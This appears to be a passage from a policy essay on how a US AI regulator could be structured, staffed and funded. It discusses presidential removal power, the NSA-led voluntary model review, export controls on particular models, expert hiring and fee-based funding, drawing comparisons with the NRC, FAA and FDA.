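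Sunstein suggests that a president could promise publicly not to fire members of an AI commission without cause. Nobody could enforce the promise, but breaking it might be embarrassing. The FINRA-like body that the administration considered in July would have the same problem, because the president can probably now dismiss the members of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which would oversee it.

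An independent body is more likely to be lawful if it investigates but does not make decisions. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist with its own functions. The Government Accountability Office already does such work and tested chatbots this year. A similar technical office could test frontier models and publish its findings if a law gave it access to the models. It could not withhold a licence, but an official who approved a model against its advice would have to defend that decision in public.

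### Government action against particular models

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the voluntary 30-day review described earlier. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models qualify. Developers and officials together choose the trusted partners that get a model first. Under the order, nothing in the section that sets up the review authorises a mandatory licence, permit or approval for new models.

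Within weeks, the government was restricting models anyway. It placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and asked OpenAI to make changes to Sol. A company that sells access online cannot easily tell which customers are foreign nationals, which may be why Anthropic switched off both models for all customers.

Eastland and Cook report that executives complained the decisions were ad hoc. A reactor applicant can read the rules beforehand, learn the NRC's reasons afterwards and go to court if it loses. The government published no comparable standard for Fable 5 or Sol. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and judicial review, so a developer has little chance of overturning one. The administration had promised not to license models, but Anthropic faced a compulsory restriction with fewer protections than a licensing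 law would normally provide.

The voluntary review has a similar weakness. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to check the assessments. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for money. The Federation also wants the government to publish its criteria for trusted partners, because early access to a powerful model is valuable and nobody can currently tell why one company qualifies and another does not.

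### Credible decisions and elected officials

Representative Ro Khanna argues that an independent body would make decisions like those made in June credible. When the White House restricts one company's model, competitors, customers and foreign governments may suspect that politics influenced the decision, even if the technical reasons were good. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan for an AI regulator in July, and Eastland and Cook report that she usually takes up policy debates only when they become politically risky for the president. A commission with published standards and members secure in their posts could more easily persuade outsiders that it would have treated a competitor's model the same way.

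Others reply that elected officials should answer for decisions this important. Keeping a model from foreign users affects diplomacy and military planning, and the president has access to intelligence that a commission might not. If an independent agency held back a valuable model for a year, voters would have nobody to punish. These critics could also object that Congress might hand a difficult decision to experts just to avoid blame for it.

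Both sides could accept a division of the work. Technical staff would determine what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, and publish as much of their findings as is safe. A senior official whom the president can dismiss would then decide whether the danger was acceptable and sign a written explanation. A court could check whether the explanation was consistent with the published standard. This would make it much harder to punish one company in secret, though the official would not have the job security that NRC commissioners once had. The Supreme Court's ruling does not prevent this arrangement, and the June restrictions would probably have drawn fewer complaints under such a procedure.

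### Staff and budgets

None of this would help unless the technical staff understood the models. The government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and developers work with it voluntarily. It is far smaller than the NRC, which has asked for about 2,600 staff and nearly $900 million for 2027. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the center's predecessor in 2024, about 1 percent of what the NRC spends. Britain's AI Security Institute is much larger than the center, with about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025.

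The staffing gap is smaller than it looks because there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors. The NRC has about 27 staff for each American reactor, though many of them work on fuel plants, waste and medical uses of radioactive material. If the British institute's technical staff oversaw six developers, it would have about 17 people for each. But the institute mainly does research and testing, and it cannot refuse a licence. An American regulator with a few hundred capable staff could probably oversee the leading developers, but it would still be many times larger than the Center.

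The NRC is losing the experience that advocates of licensing admire. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. The White House also wants a 24.2 percent cut to the budget of the inspector general who investigates the agency.

Nieh says that the NRC needs fewer people for the same work. In EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*, a Senate committee's account of the hearing, he credited recent reforms with saving 30 positions in licensing and 40 in oversight. Those 70 are about a third of the 196 positions the White House wants to cut, though he mentioned further savings in administration. Crowell worried that the faster reviews had worked because applications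 arrived almost one at a time. AI developers often release models within weeks of one another, so an AI regulator would have to plan for several reviews at once.

In March, NRC officials were also proposing to cut yearly inspection hours by 40 percent overall and by 56 percent for emergency preparedness. One official, Jeremy Groom, said that inspectors found few problems in these mature programmes. An NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had made significant discoveries that plants had missed. Both could be right, and inspections that rarely find problems may still be worth doing if those problems are serious. The argument for fewer inspections also depends on decades of good results from similar plants, and AI developers have no such record.

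### Hiring people who understand frontier models

Pay is the obvious obstacle to hiring experts. Most American civil servants on the general pay scale cannot earn much more than $195,000 a year, while researchers at the leading AI companies often receive several times that, including shares. The British institute has advertised research jobs at up to about £145,000, which is high for the civil service but well below what the companies offer. It has still hired experienced people, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some researchers will accept less money for access to several companies' models and a chance to influence policy.

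An AI regulator would find it harder than the NRC to keep its examiners' knowledge current. An NRC engineer can spend a career on reactors that change slowly, but someone who left an AI company three years ago may never have worked with the methods it uses now. The regulator would need a steady flow of people from industry, and many would expect to go back. An examiner who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason not to annoy it. Congress could require a waiting period before examiners join a company they have reviewed, but a long one would put off some of the best candidates. The regulator could also pay research centres or non-profits to do some of the testing, because they can offer higher salaries than the civil service.

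A regulator without its own experts has to rely on the company's experts. A Just Security article attributes the Boeing 737 MAX crashes to gradual regulatory capture that allowed the industry to certify itself. The Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. An AI agency in the same position might accept a developer's test results because nobody on its staff could design a better test. Even a small team would help if it could choose its own tests and run them on the company's model.

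### Industry fees

Charging companies is the simplest way to pay for such a team. In 2025 the NRC set its hourly rate at $318, or $148 for advanced reactor applicants. At the full rate, 20 people working for a month on one AI model would cost its developer about $1.1 million, a tiny fraction of the cost of training. A reviewer who billed 1,500 hours a year would bring in $477,000 for salary, equipment and overheads. That would not be enough to hire the best-paid researchers, but it would cover good ones if Congress relaxed the limits on federal salaries.

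Whether fees give an industry influence over its regulator depends on who controls the money. Reactor owners have less leverage than a company that hires its own evaluator, because they must pay the NRC and cannot switch to a more lenient regulator. Fees can still give an industry some say. American drug companies have paid fees for reviews since 1992, and the Food and Drug Administration renegotiates the fees and its target review times with them every five years. The companies have mainly gained faster reviews, which also help patients if the reviewers are not rushed into mistakes.

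An AI agency would collect fees from very few companies. If five developers each paid a fifth of a $100 million budget, a threat by one of them to move its training abroad would put $20 million of the agency's income at risk. Congress could reduce that pressure by setting the budget in advance and basing charges on companies' American revenue rather than the number of models they submit. A yearly charge would also remove the complaint that hourly fees reward slow reviews.

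Charging licensees fees would not protect an AI agency from politicians, though. Licensees pay most of the NRC's budget, yet the White House has proposed cutting its funding by about 8 percent. An opinion writer for Fierce Network points out that the cut would save taxpayers comparatively little, and suspects the real aim is to weaken the regulator. Congress could let an AI agency collect and spend its fees without yearly approval, as it does for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. That would make the agency's funding more secure, but the president could probably still fire its head.
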